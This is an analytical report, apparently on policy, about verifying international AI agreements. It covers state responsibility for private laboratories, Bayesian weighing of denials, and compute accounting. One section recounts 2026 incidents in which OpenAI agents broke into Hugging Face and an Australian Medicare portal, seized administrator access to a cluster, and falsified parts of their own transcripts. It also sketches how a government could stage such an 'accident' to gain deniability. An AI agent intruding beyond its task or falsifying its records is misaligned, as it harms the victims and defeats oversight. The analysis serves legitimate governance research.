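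Kania and Laskai found that Chinese strategists treat the American system partly as a model. Chinese writing on defence industries commonly classifies the United States as integrating its military and civilian sectors, and Japan as hiding military capacity inside civilian companies. Chinese authors therefore usually apply their term for private cover to Japan rather than the United States.

John McEntee, a former Trump White House official who lobbies for Tencent, argued that by the Pentagon's logic Ford and GM should count as "American military companies", Business Today reported. Like Alibaba's point about regulators, this is a fair objection to the list. It is less persuasive as an argument about state control, because Ford could fight a Pentagon demand in court, as Anthropic did. Still, Beijing would probably distrust an American claim of ignorance as much as Washington distrusts Chinese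 ones.

### Could Washington direct a laboratory in secret?

The simplest method would be a classified contract with a willing laboratory. The employees involved would hold security clearances and could go to prison for disclosing the work. American securities law also lets the government excuse a listed company from some accounting disclosures on national security grounds, so a large secret payment might not appear clearly in the company's accounts.

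Courts offer less protection here than they did in Anthropic's dispute, because a willing company would not sue. The government can also ask judges to dismiss other people's suits if the evidence would reveal state secrets. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit for this reason. The suit accused Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, of helping the CIA fly prisoners to countries where interrogators tortured them.

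Staff are probably the greater obstacle. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About a dozen reportedly resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. Many researchers at American laboratories are also foreign citizens, who generally cannot get security clearances. A classified project would therefore have to exclude some of the best engineers, and their colleagues might wonder why. But suspicion doesn't always lead to disclosure; Caflisch doubted Crypto's algorithms for years and stayed until 1995.

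If one laboratory refused, the government could ask another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it approaches four laboratories in turn, each with a 30 per cent chance of agreeing. The chance that at least one agrees is 76 per cent. If each refusal also carries a 20 per cent chance that someone tells the press and ends the project, the chance of finding a partner without exposure falls to about 61 per cent. A government that knew the companies well would start with those most likely to agree. Dependence on federal contracts would make a laboratory more willing, although one with large commercial sales could more easily refuse.

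### Differences from China

The United States differs in kind from China in having independent courts. Judge Lin publicly ruled against the government in a dispute with the Pentagon, and no Chinese company could expect a similar ruling against China's military. American newspapers can also publish secrets that officials have asked them to withhold. The Chinese Communist Party has cells inside many private companies, while neither major American party has anything similar.

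Most of the other differences are differences of degree. Both governments buy AI from nominally private developers, own shares in technology companies, control who may see sensitive data and can punish a company that refuses to cooperate. Washington usually has to cite a statute and defend its actions in court, while Beijing can more easily use informal pressure. But Washington has also done so, as when Trump demanded, without relying on any statute, that Intel's chief executive resign.

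Other governments should therefore give an American denial somewhat more weight than a Chinese one, mainly because a court, a journalist or a former employee is more likely to expose a false American denial. The difference would be smallest for a classified project at a willing laboratory, because neither the company nor the government would want to go to court, and any exposure might come years after the model was in use.

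## Judging a claim of involuntary breach: the AI agent incidents of 2026

No international AI limits exist, so nobody has yet had to judge a government's claim that a laboratory broke one without the government's knowledge. But in 2026 OpenAI caused harm that it said was unintended, and outsiders had to decide whether to believe it. In July its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September Australia learned that another OpenAI agent had entered a web portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

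### Who disclosed what, and when

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, during a test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped them, and the company disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its part and said the models had gone "to extreme lengths" to find answers to the test.

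That first statement said OpenAI's security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. But OpenAI's fuller account of 26 August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), said that in late May an internal team had seen an agent reach the internet without permission. It also said that the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious the agents' behaviour was, and that testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

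In the Medicare case, the victim did not notice the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. An agent researching medical spending got into the portal early on 19 June, Australian time, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after searching its old training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later.

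| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Victim knew of a problem | By 16 July | 11 September |
| OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| Public knew of OpenAI's role | 21 July | By 24 September |

By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents in which its agents did things their users did not intend, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

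### Why people believed OpenAI

Neither Hugging Face nor the Australian government publicly suggested that Washington had directed the agents. OpenAI's own admissions were probably the most persuasive evidence for its account in the Australian case. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Services Australia might not have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. A company hiding a deliberate theft would be unlikely to tell the victim. This argument is weaker for Hugging Face, which was already investigating and might have identified OpenAI anyway.

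The targets also made little sense for a government. The Medicare portal held general statistics, and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the hack minor. The United States already shares intelligence with Australia, and if it wanted Australian secrets, it could find more valuable targets. At Hugging Face, the agents were looking for help with a test that OpenAI had set.

Hugging Face could compare OpenAI's account with records from its own servers, which were valuable because OpenAI did not control them. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the records could show only what the agents did on Hugging Face's servers, and would probably look the same if somebody at OpenAI had told the agents to go there.

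The main outside examination came from METR, an American organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, starting on 29 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that they took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them over 1,000 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. The researchers disagreed with OpenAI's first statement about the motive, and their willingness to do so makes their report more believable. They found that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored and were less interested in stealing answers.

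OpenAI had asked for the investigation, chosen the dates it would cover, and kept the right to remove non-public information from the report. METR said the report noted any removal that was important to its conclusions. The researchers also admitted that they worried harsh findings might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry had affected some of their wording.

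More importantly for a claim of involuntary breach, they studied what the agents did, not who at OpenAI knew about it. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit, and they did not check the claims in its report. Their evidence makes a human order look unlikely, because the transcripts show agents working out for themselves what to attack. It is much weaker evidence on whether managers had chosen to ignore the warnings in May.

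Even the transcripts were not completely reliable. The agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of those that METR evaluated, on a small scale. An inspector who relied on an agent's own records to clear a government might therefore be misled by changes the agent had made, even if no human had altered them.

A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected to OpenAI taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms. The reader wanted laws to compel investigations of serious incidents, with the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has. METR has also called for more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it thinks investigators need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts,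 search the training data and interview staff. If officials were suspected of directing a breach, the interviews would matter most, since an official's request might not appear in the computer records.

Australia tested OpenAI's account less thoroughly. The government's review began from that account, and its *Terms of Reference*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), already described the incident as "mis-aligned activity during an internet research task". The review examined whether Australia's laws and procedures could cope with such incidents, not whether OpenAI was telling the truth. The government accepted the review's 18 recommendations in November but kept the findings secret, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

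The Australian government had little reason to press harder. The damage was small, the company came from an allied country, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) notes that the government wants American AI companies to invest in Australia. Australia lost little by accepting the claim, as the United States had lost little by accepting China's account of the ring magnets, although OpenAI's claim was also probably true.

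### What the delays cost

For five days in July, the public knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face but did not know whose it was. The delay did little extra damage because Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion. Five days would be a long time if an unidentified agent had entered a Chinese power company's systems and Beijing had to decide whether the United States was attacking. An earlier delay mattered more, because OpenAI might have prevented the attack if it had followed up on what its staff saw in May.

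In Australia, 83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's email, and OpenAI knew about the breach for at least 29 of them. During that time other hackers could have used the same flaw in the portal. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that AI had cut the typical time between someone finding a flaw and someone exploiting it to about 10 hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

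Kwon said OpenAI waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact technical counterparts. Both explanations are believable. A company that reports early will get some details wrong, and its later corrections may look like a changing story, as China's did over the magnets. But the delay made an accident look more like concealment. OpenAI has since promised to report what it knows immediately, and it told New South Wales about a later hack within 48 hours.

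The delay also caused political embarrassment. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, weeks after OpenAI had recorded the breach and about a week before it notified the government. If Altman had not heard about the breach, he could have truthfully told Marles he knew of no such incident. On 28 September OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

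### An excuse for the firm as well as the government

When a company deliberately exceeds a training cap, its government can say that it did not know. If the company uses AI agents, the government can also say that the company did not intend the breach. OpenAI described the Hugging Face attack as "dangerous actions that no human directed". If an agent broke an AI limit without human direction and the government had no part in it, the breach would be involuntary.

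A government could also arrange such an accident. OpenAI had removed some safeguards for the hacking test, and many of its agents were working on tasks they could not solve. A security agency could ask a company to repeat those conditions with a task for which a particular foreign network would seem likely to hold useful information. Nobody would have to tell the agents to attack it. Like the officials who kept buying unrequested hacks from i-Soon, the agency would know roughly what to expect without naming a victim.

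Kwon told the Australian inquiry that others might intentionally use agents to do the kind of thing OpenAI's agents had done by accident. Burke said that nobody should be able to argue they "did not know the computer was loaded". His point is about who should be responsible, and it doesn't help a foreign government decide what happened.

The excuse of an involuntary breach is much more plausible for some AI limits than for others. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters in July, so an agent might conceivably start an unauthorised computing job. But a run of 10^27 operations would occupy about 100,000 chips for months, and staff would almost certainly notice that their other work had stopped. An agent can break into a network in a few days without anyone at the company noticing. The excuse would therefore be more convincing from a government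 that had promised to keep AI agents out of foreign power grids than from one that had promised to cap training.

### What governments know about their laboratories

No US federal law requires AI developers to report incidents like these to the government. President Trump had already revoked the order that required them to report very large training runs. The Commerce Department tests some models before release under voluntary agreements, but this testing could easily miss the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, which was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release.

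California requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state emergency office within 15 days. The state's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so the Medicare breach might not have qualified. In Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that companies currently decide for themselves whether to report what their agents do, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

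If an Australian diplomat had asked Washington in July whether an American company had entered the Medicare portal, an American official could have honestly said that he did not know. OpenAI did not know either. But the official's ignorance would still have followed from the government's decision not to require reports.

China has more rules, but several agencies share oversight of AI. The internet regulator registers algorithms and assesses services offered to the public. The industry ministry handles telecommunications and reports of software flaws, the National Development and Reform Commission plans large computing projects, and the science ministry issues rules on research ethics. The police and the MSS have their own powers to demand records. Each agency could know part of what a laboratory was doing without anyone combining that information.

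Since November 2025, Chinese network operators have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. The duty falls on whoever runs the affected network, so it fits a hacked company better than a laboratory whose agent hacks somebody abroad. Beijing would probably learn quickly about an attack on Alibaba's servers, but it might hear nothing if Alibaba's agents attacked a server in Sydney.

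The Medicare documents also show how slowly information can move within a government. OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours, until staff made their daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office did not find out for several more days. If a journalist had asked Albanese on 16 September whether an AI agent had breached Medicare, a denial would have been sincere, even though one of his agencies had held the evidence for six days.

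Australia may require companies to report on AI safety. The review's recommendations ask officials to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", but they do not create a duty or set a starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Such a duty would make it easier to check a government's claim that it did not know about a breach, because either the company broke the law by not reporting, or it sent a report and the government has to explain what happened to it.

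### Access for inspectors and the odds of innocence

State B can learn more from whether State A admits inspectors than from what State A says. Suppose, for illustration, that a government would grant prompt access with probability 0.6 after an involuntary breach and 0.1 after a directed one. It might refuse after an involuntary breach to protect trade secrets or military work, and it might grant access after a directed breach because it was confident that inspectors would find nothing.

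Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a belief on new evidence, says that

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | involuntary) / P(evidence | directed).

If State A grants prompt access, the fraction is 0.6/0.1, or 6. If State B starts with even odds, 1 to 1, it should move to 6 to 1 in favour of an involuntary breach, a probability of 6/7, or 86 per cent. A more suspicious State B might think a directed breach four times as likely as an involuntary one. It would then start at 1 to 4 and should move to 6 to 4, or 60 per cent.

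If State A refuses, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.9, and the fraction is 4/9. Even odds become 4 to 9, or 31 per cent. Odds of 1 to 4 become 4 to 36, or 10 per cent.

| Probability that the breach was involuntary | Even starting odds | Starting odds of 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reply | 50% | 20% |
| After a bare denial | 50% | 20% |
| After prompt access | 86% | 60% |
| After refusal | 31% | 10% |

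A bare denial changes nothing here because guilty and innocent governments always issue one, which makes the fraction 1/1. An angrier denial from State A, or one from a more senior minister, would make no difference either, unless guilty governments found it harder to give than innocent ones.

Granting access is informative only because a guilty government fears what inspectors might find, and that fear fades as it gains time to hide evidence. Suppose that State A delays for six months, deletes records and coaches witnesses, so that a guilty government would now grant access with probability 0.5. The fraction falls to 1.2, and starting from even odds, the probability that State A is innocent rises to only 55 per cent. Preparation does not always work. The Soviet Union spent a long time preparing its biological sites for the 1991 visits, but this failed because the visitors could check what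 they saw against a defector's account. The table covers only State A's willingness to let inspectors in, and what they find could matter more.

Refusal can also be weaker evidence of guilt than it is in the table. Chinese law restricts what companies can show foreign authorities, and in June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its newest models. Suppose that such obstacles lowered an innocent government's probability of granting prompt access to 0.2, while a guilty government's stayed at 0.1. A refusal would then lower a 50 per cent probability of innocence only to 47 per cent. State B would learn almost nothing, and an innocent State A would lose its best chance to clear itself. Governments could avoid this by resolving the legal obstacles before any breach.

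### Jervis on seeing rivals as too centralised

The two columns of the table differ only in State B's suspicion before it receives any evidence. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave reasons to expect rivals to start out too suspicious. In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968) and *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argued that governments tend to see other states as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are. They underestimate how often internal bargaining, misunderstandings or subordinates who ignore instructions cause another state's behaviour. One reason is that officials see the confusion in their own government every day but know little about how another government makes decisions.

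An incident during the Cuban missile crisis fits his argument. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without Moscow's permission. Several of President Kennedy's advisers took the attack as a deliberate escalation by the Soviet leadership and wanted to retaliate. Kennedy held back, which gave Moscow time to show that it wanted a settlement.

Jervis also observed that governments often mistake a foreign ministry's position for that of the whole state, because the ministry is their main source of information about that state. A Chinese diplomat might sincerely deny a training run that a military institute had paid for. If American officials later learned of the payment, they would probably conclude that he had lied.

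The same bias would affect how State B reads a refusal. A company's lawyers or a cautious data regulator might turn inspectors away without consulting any senior official. State B would probably see a decision by the country's leaders and treat bureaucratic caution as strong evidence against State A. The bias would then count against State A twice, in the starting odds and in the weight given to the evidence.

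If OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese health portal, Chinese officials would have had the same emails and transcripts as Australian officials did. But they would also have remembered Crypto AG and Snowden, and might have suspected that American intelligence had written the transcripts. American officials would probably have been just as suspicious of a Chinese company's agents, because many of them believe that military-civil fusion has left Chinese companies no longer separate from the state.

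Jervis drew on diplomatic history and psychological experiments, which show that the error happens but not how often. Governments can also err in the other direction. Outside experts took Moscow's story about contaminated meat seriously for over a decade, and the centrally directed weapons programme was real. Jervis's argument is a good reason to consider that a rival may not control its companies, but not a basis for estimating how likely that is at the outset.

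### The dispute over whether breaches are usually unintended

One way to choose starting odds is to ask how often states break treaties on purpose. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two lawyers who had served in the US government, argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that they seldom do. They thought that most states keep most of their promises, and that most breaches happen because the treaty is ambiguous, or because the government lacks the money or skill to carry it out or needs more time. They noted that many treaties formally bind governments but aim to change what private companies and citizens do, which is harder for a government to control than its own conduct. They therefore preferred to help violators comply, and thought sanctions were rarely useful.

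George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was generally high but thought this was because most treaties required little. A state has no reason to cheat on a promise to do what it had already planned. They measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties give states more to gain by cheating, so they need stronger enforcement. If so, a good record under shallow treaties is weak evidence of how states would behave under a deeper one.

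The difference greatly changes the odds. Someone persuaded by Chayes and Chayes might start at 4 to 1 in favour of an involuntary breach. With the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, prompt access would raise the probability that the breach was involuntary from 80 to 96 per cent, while a refusal would lower it to 64 per cent. Someone who thought a deep treaty had made cheating tempting might start at 1 to 4, and a refusal would then lower the probability from 20 to 10 per cent.

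The dispute is hard to settle by counting past breaches. If a government successfully used a private company as cover, an outsider would probably record the breach as a failure of control, which would seem to support Chayes and Chayes. The argument made by Downs and his colleagues is also hard to test, because nobody can observe what a state would have done if it had never signed.

Both arguments apply to AI limits, but to different breaches. Governments know little about what happens inside laboratories, so accidents and careless breaches would probably be common, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. Downs and his colleagues' argument matters more for a cap that stops a country from training a model it badly wants. A cap of 10^27 operations would be shallow if nobody planned to exceed it. It would deepen as developers approached it, and State B should then become more suspicious, even though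 the agreement's text had not changed.

Frequent accidents would also make deliberate breaches easier to hide. Suppose that State A's AI agents accidentally break into 100 foreign networks a year, and that its government deliberately breaks into two more. Only about 2 per cent of the intrusions would be deliberate. But the government would choose targets that it values, while the accidents would occur wherever the agents' tasks led. If 5 of the accidental intrusions and both deliberate ones reached sensitive military networks, 2 in 7 of the intrusions into such networks would be deliberate. For any one of those seven, State B could start with odds of 5 to 2 in favour of an accident. If State A then refused prompt access to the laboratory, the two explanations would be almost equally likely.

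## Treaty rules that make a state answer for its firms

The main reason State B has to judge whether State A ordered a breach is that State B's response depends on the answer. A treaty could change that by making State A responsible for its laboratories' breaches, whatever its officials knew. Under general international law, a state is not responsible for what private companies do unless a treaty says otherwise, so a government that cheats through a company gains legal protection as well as deniability.

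### When a company's act counts as the state's

The general rules come from the International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts that spent more than 40 years on its articles on state responsibility. Courts treat most of the articles as customary law, which binds states without their signature, although the articles are not a treaty. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. Attribution matters because a state may normally retaliate with otherwise illegal measures only against the state responsible. If State B suspended a trade agreement over a breach that was legally the laboratory's alone, State B would itself be breaking the law.

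Suppose the agreement bars only the two states themselves from training a model with more than 10^27 operations, and a private laboratory in State A has trained one with three times that number.

Article 4 treats the conduct of any state organ as the state's own, whatever the organ's rank or function. A ministry or provincial office that commissioned the run would be an organ, though the laboratory is not, and the state would be responsible even if its cabinet and foreign minister knew nothing about the run. Article 7 extends the rule to officials who exceed their powers or disobey orders while acting in an official capacity. A general who took a bribe to let centrifuges leave a guarded laboratory could make his state responsible, even though he had violated its policy.

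Article 5 covers companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, but only while they exercise it. A private railway with police powers acts for the state when its guards arrest someone, but not when it sells tickets. Training a model is more like selling tickets, even if the government owns shares in the company. Article 5 might apply if State A had let the laboratory certify its own compliance on the state's behalf, because a false certificate could then be an official act.

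Article 8 is the rule most likely to decide the case. It attributes a company's conduct to the state if the company is "in fact acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state. Instructions, direction or control is each enough alone, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the rule. Owning the company is not enough. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal declined to hold Iran responsible for property its state oil company had seized, because nobody had proved that the government used its ownership to direct the seizure. By the same reasoning, the ring-magnet sale to Pakistan would not automatically have been an act of China, although the state-owned seller must have known what the magnets were for.

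If officials in State A told the laboratory to exceed the cap, the run would be State A's act. If they found out and kept quiet, it probably would not be, because they gave no instruction. Under Article 8, a breach that a government knowingly tolerates is usually the company's own, even though politically it amounts to a directed breach.

Under Article 11, a state can also become responsible for private conduct if it later "acknowledges and adopts" that conduct as its own. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the militants' 1979 occupation of the American embassy in Tehran became an act of Iran only when Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved it and decided to prolong it. State A would not adopt the run just by admitting that the model exists or praising its engineers. State B would have a better argument if State A's army took over the model, but State A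 could reply that using a product does not mean adopting the way it was made. A treaty could settle this by counting any government use of a forbidden model as adoption.

### Effective control and overall control

In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and paid the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government. Nicaragua sued, and in 1986 the ICJ held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras but not for their atrocities in general. To hold it responsible for those, Nicaragua had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. Heavy subsidies, and even general control over a force that depended on American help, were not enough.

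This test is hard to meet in the laboratory's case. State A could subsidise the laboratory, help it get chips and buy most of its products, and the run would still not be State A's act. State B would need evidence about the run itself, such as a record of an instruction to exceed the cap or of a government manager controlling the training schedule, and State A would hold most of that evidence.

In 1999 the UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test in the appeal of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. To decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, the judges asked whether Yugoslavia had "overall control" of the Bosnian Serb forces. The test required Yugoslavia to have helped plan and supervise military operations, beyond supplying money and equipment, but did not require proof that it had directed each one. If defence officials in State A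 sat on the committee that planned the laboratory's research and reviewed its results, the run might be State A's act under this test even if no record showed that they had approved it. But the tribunal designed the test for armed groups with a chain of command, and a court might not extend it to a company.

The ICJ returned to the question in 2007, when it had to decide whether Serbia was responsible for the 1995 Srebrenica massacre. The court applied the effective control test, held that overall control did not apply, and found that the killings were not attributable to Serbia (Cassese 2007, *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*). Antonio Cassese, who was defending a test he had helped to write as a judge in the Tadić appeal, thought the court was wrong about organised armed groups. His position has some practical appeal, because governments seldom put illegal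 instructions on paper, but the 2007 judgment is the better guide to how the ICJ would treat State A.

### The separate duty to prevent

The killings were not Serbia's act, but it still lost part of the case. Morgan-Foster and Savoie (2007), in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*, report that the court found that Serbia, by failing to act, had breached its own duty to prevent the genocide of more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslims.

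The court described this as a duty of due diligence. A state must use the means reasonably available to it once it knows, or should normally have known, of a serious risk, but it does not have to succeed. *Separate opinion of Judge Ranjeva* questions whether an approach that focuses on one state's conduct could cover all the duties that states owe under the Genocide Convention. That objection matters less for a two-party AI agreement, since Ranjeva accepted that the method suits bilateral relations. The court's decision on compensation is more worrying for State B. The court awarded none, because Bosnia had not shown that the massacre would have been averted if Serbia had tried to stop it.

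No general rule requires a state to prevent large training runs, so the duty would have to come from the agreement. Even if the agreement says each party shall "ensure" that nobody in its jurisdiction exceeds the cap, that may not amount to a guarantee. In 2011 a chamber of the UN's law of the sea tribunal interpreted similar wording about private companies that mine the deep seabed under a state's sponsorship. It held that the sponsoring state must pass suitable laws and do its utmost to enforce them, but is not automatically liable if the company still breaks the rules. It added that riskier activities require more diligence.

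Under this standard, State A would probably be in breach if it had the power to demand records of large runs but never used it. It would probably not be in breach if competent inspectors had asked the right questions and the laboratory had lied to them. Between these cases, much is open to dispute, such as how many inspectors are enough.

A court can also reject a government's claim of ignorance without a confession or a leaked document. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Albania denied laying the mines or knowing about them, and nobody proved who had laid them. The ICJ still held Albania responsible in 1949 for failing to warn the ships. It refused to infer knowledge from Albania's control of its waters alone. But that control made direct proof hard for Britain to get, so the court allowed more use of circumstantial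 evidence. It concluded that nobody could have laid the mines unseen on a coast that Albania watched so closely. State B could similarly argue that a government which surveys its data centres must have noticed 100,000 chips running for months, though it would be harder to show that the government knew what the chips were computing.

| What happened in State A | Is the run State A's own act? | Did State A fail in due diligence? | Does State A answer under strict state responsibility? |
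|---|---|---|---|
| The government could not stop the laboratory | No | Probably not, if it tried | Yes |
| The government did not look | No | Probably | Yes |
| The government tolerated the run | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| The government paid but gave no instructions | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| The government ordered the run | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the second and third columns, State A could still try two common excuses, but the law limits both. A state cannot justify a breach by pointing to its own statutes, so State A could not rely on the fact that its laws did not cover chips rented abroad. It could also plead force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes compliance materially impossible. Article 23 excludes this plea if the state's own conduct helped to cause the situation or if the state had assumed the risk. A government that had abolished the reporting of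 large runs would find it hard to argue that it had not helped to cause the situation. A treaty could also exclude the plea by stating that each party assumes the risk of breaches by private developers and their AI agents.

### The Outer Space Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention

States have occasionally agreed to answer for private companies. In the 1960s the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted to allow private business there. They compromised in Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, whether government agencies or private bodies carry them out. It also requires the appropriate state to provide "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities.

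The case of Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, shows how the rule applies to a company that disobeys its government. American regulators refused it permission to launch four tiny satellites because they feared the satellites would be too small to track. The company launched them anyway in January 2018 on an Indian rocket. This broke American licensing rules, and the regulators fined the company $900,000 after they found out. Under Article VI, the United States was still answerable to other countries for the satellites, even though it had refused permission. The satellites harmed nobody, so no government had much reason to press the point, and the case does not show how the rule would work in a serious dispute.

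If an AI agreement copied Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, State B would only have to prove that the run took place and that it was a "national activity" of State A. The treaty does not define that phrase, and lawyers disagree about whether it depends on a company's nationality, where the company operates, or both. An AI agreement would need a clearer rule to cover cases like the hypothetical laboratory, which used chips in a third country. It could hold each state responsible both for companies based on its territory and for computing done there, so two governments would sometimes be responsible for the same run.

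Space law is less helpful on remedies. The 1972 Liability Convention requires the launching state to pay for any damage its space objects cause on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. A forbidden AI model may cause no measurable damage until someone uses it, so an AI agreement would have to set consequences for the training itself.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, works mainly through national law. Article VII requires each party to forbid people and companies on its territory to do anything the convention forbids to states, and to make violations a crime, including those its citizens commit abroad. If a private chemist made nerve gas despite such a law, the state would not automatically be in breach, so the convention does not go as far as Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty.

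Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention closes the gap that the Nicaragua judgment left. Under it, a party may not "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention forbids. A government that paid a company to make a chemical weapon would therefore break the convention by paying, and nobody would need to prove that it controlled the company. Similar wording in an AI agreement would cover State A's subsidies if State A knew what they were for. It would arguably also cover repeated purchases of work that a state never requested, such as the files Chinese agencies bought from i-Soon, because continued buying encourages firms to do more of it.

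Private companies are also subject to inspection under the convention. Those that handle listed chemicals above certain quantities report to a national authority, which passes the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The organisation's inspectors visit some of the plants. Any party can request a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory, whoever owns it. The inspected state has no right to refuse, although it can shield equipment and papers unrelated to chemical weapons.

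No party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may have feared retaliatory requests, or the embarrassment of finding nothing. The American law that implements the convention also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, which the convention does not allow. A strong legal right to inspect may therefore be weaker evidence of access than the routine visits, which happen more than a hundred times in a normal year.

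### What the AI proposals check

Researchers who design AI agreements have worked mainly on detection. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) examine how the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with an agreement. They assume that governments will play a major part in future AI projects and that any cheater will be a well-resourced state, though they say many of their methods could also apply to companies.

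Inspectors would start by locating the chips. They could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras, or new chips could report their own approximate location. The inspectors would then do what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Each data centre's operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check the entries, and the operator tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

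At roughly 10^15 operations a second per chip, a run of 10^27 operations takes about 11.6 million chip-days. A site with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days in a year, so verifiers would have to account for about 68 per cent of them to rule out such a run. In a country with a million chips, they would have to account for about 97 per cent.

None of this depends on who owns the data centre. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise proposes ways to check that "no actor" has hidden data centres. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use separate devices to monitor either traffic between chips or physical signs such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

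Checks that apply regardless of who owns a laboratory suit an AI limit well, because a government cannot escape them by moving a project from a ministry to a company. But the chips and sensors need years of research before states could trust them, and they can show only what a laboratory computed. To learn whether an official asked for the run, State B would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblowing and interviews relatively simple to set up but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends largely on participants' loyalty and skill at lying. The evidence about officials is therefore likely to remain weaker than the evidence about the run, which is an argument for rules that do not require proof of what officials knew.

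Baker and colleagues also suggest that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, or as grounds for presuming, as nuclear inspectors may, that the state has something to hide. State B would then have a remedy even if it never learned what the laboratory had done. Such a rule is fair only if secrecy and export laws leave an honest government free to comply.

The most ambitious proposal is a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and Thiergart worked. It would halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In a post, a member of MIRI's team answers the objection that China would cheat. Inspectors would track chips from the factory to registered data centres, and developers would report even medium-sized training runs.

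MIRI would also put auditors inside companies. In its example, OpenAI stops frontier research and sells products based on existing models, while auditors from the United States and China check that it does nothing else. American nuclear power stations already have resident government inspectors. An auditor who worked in the building every day might notice visits from defence officials, which no sensor would record, but few governments would accept a foreign auditor in a laboratory that also did military work.

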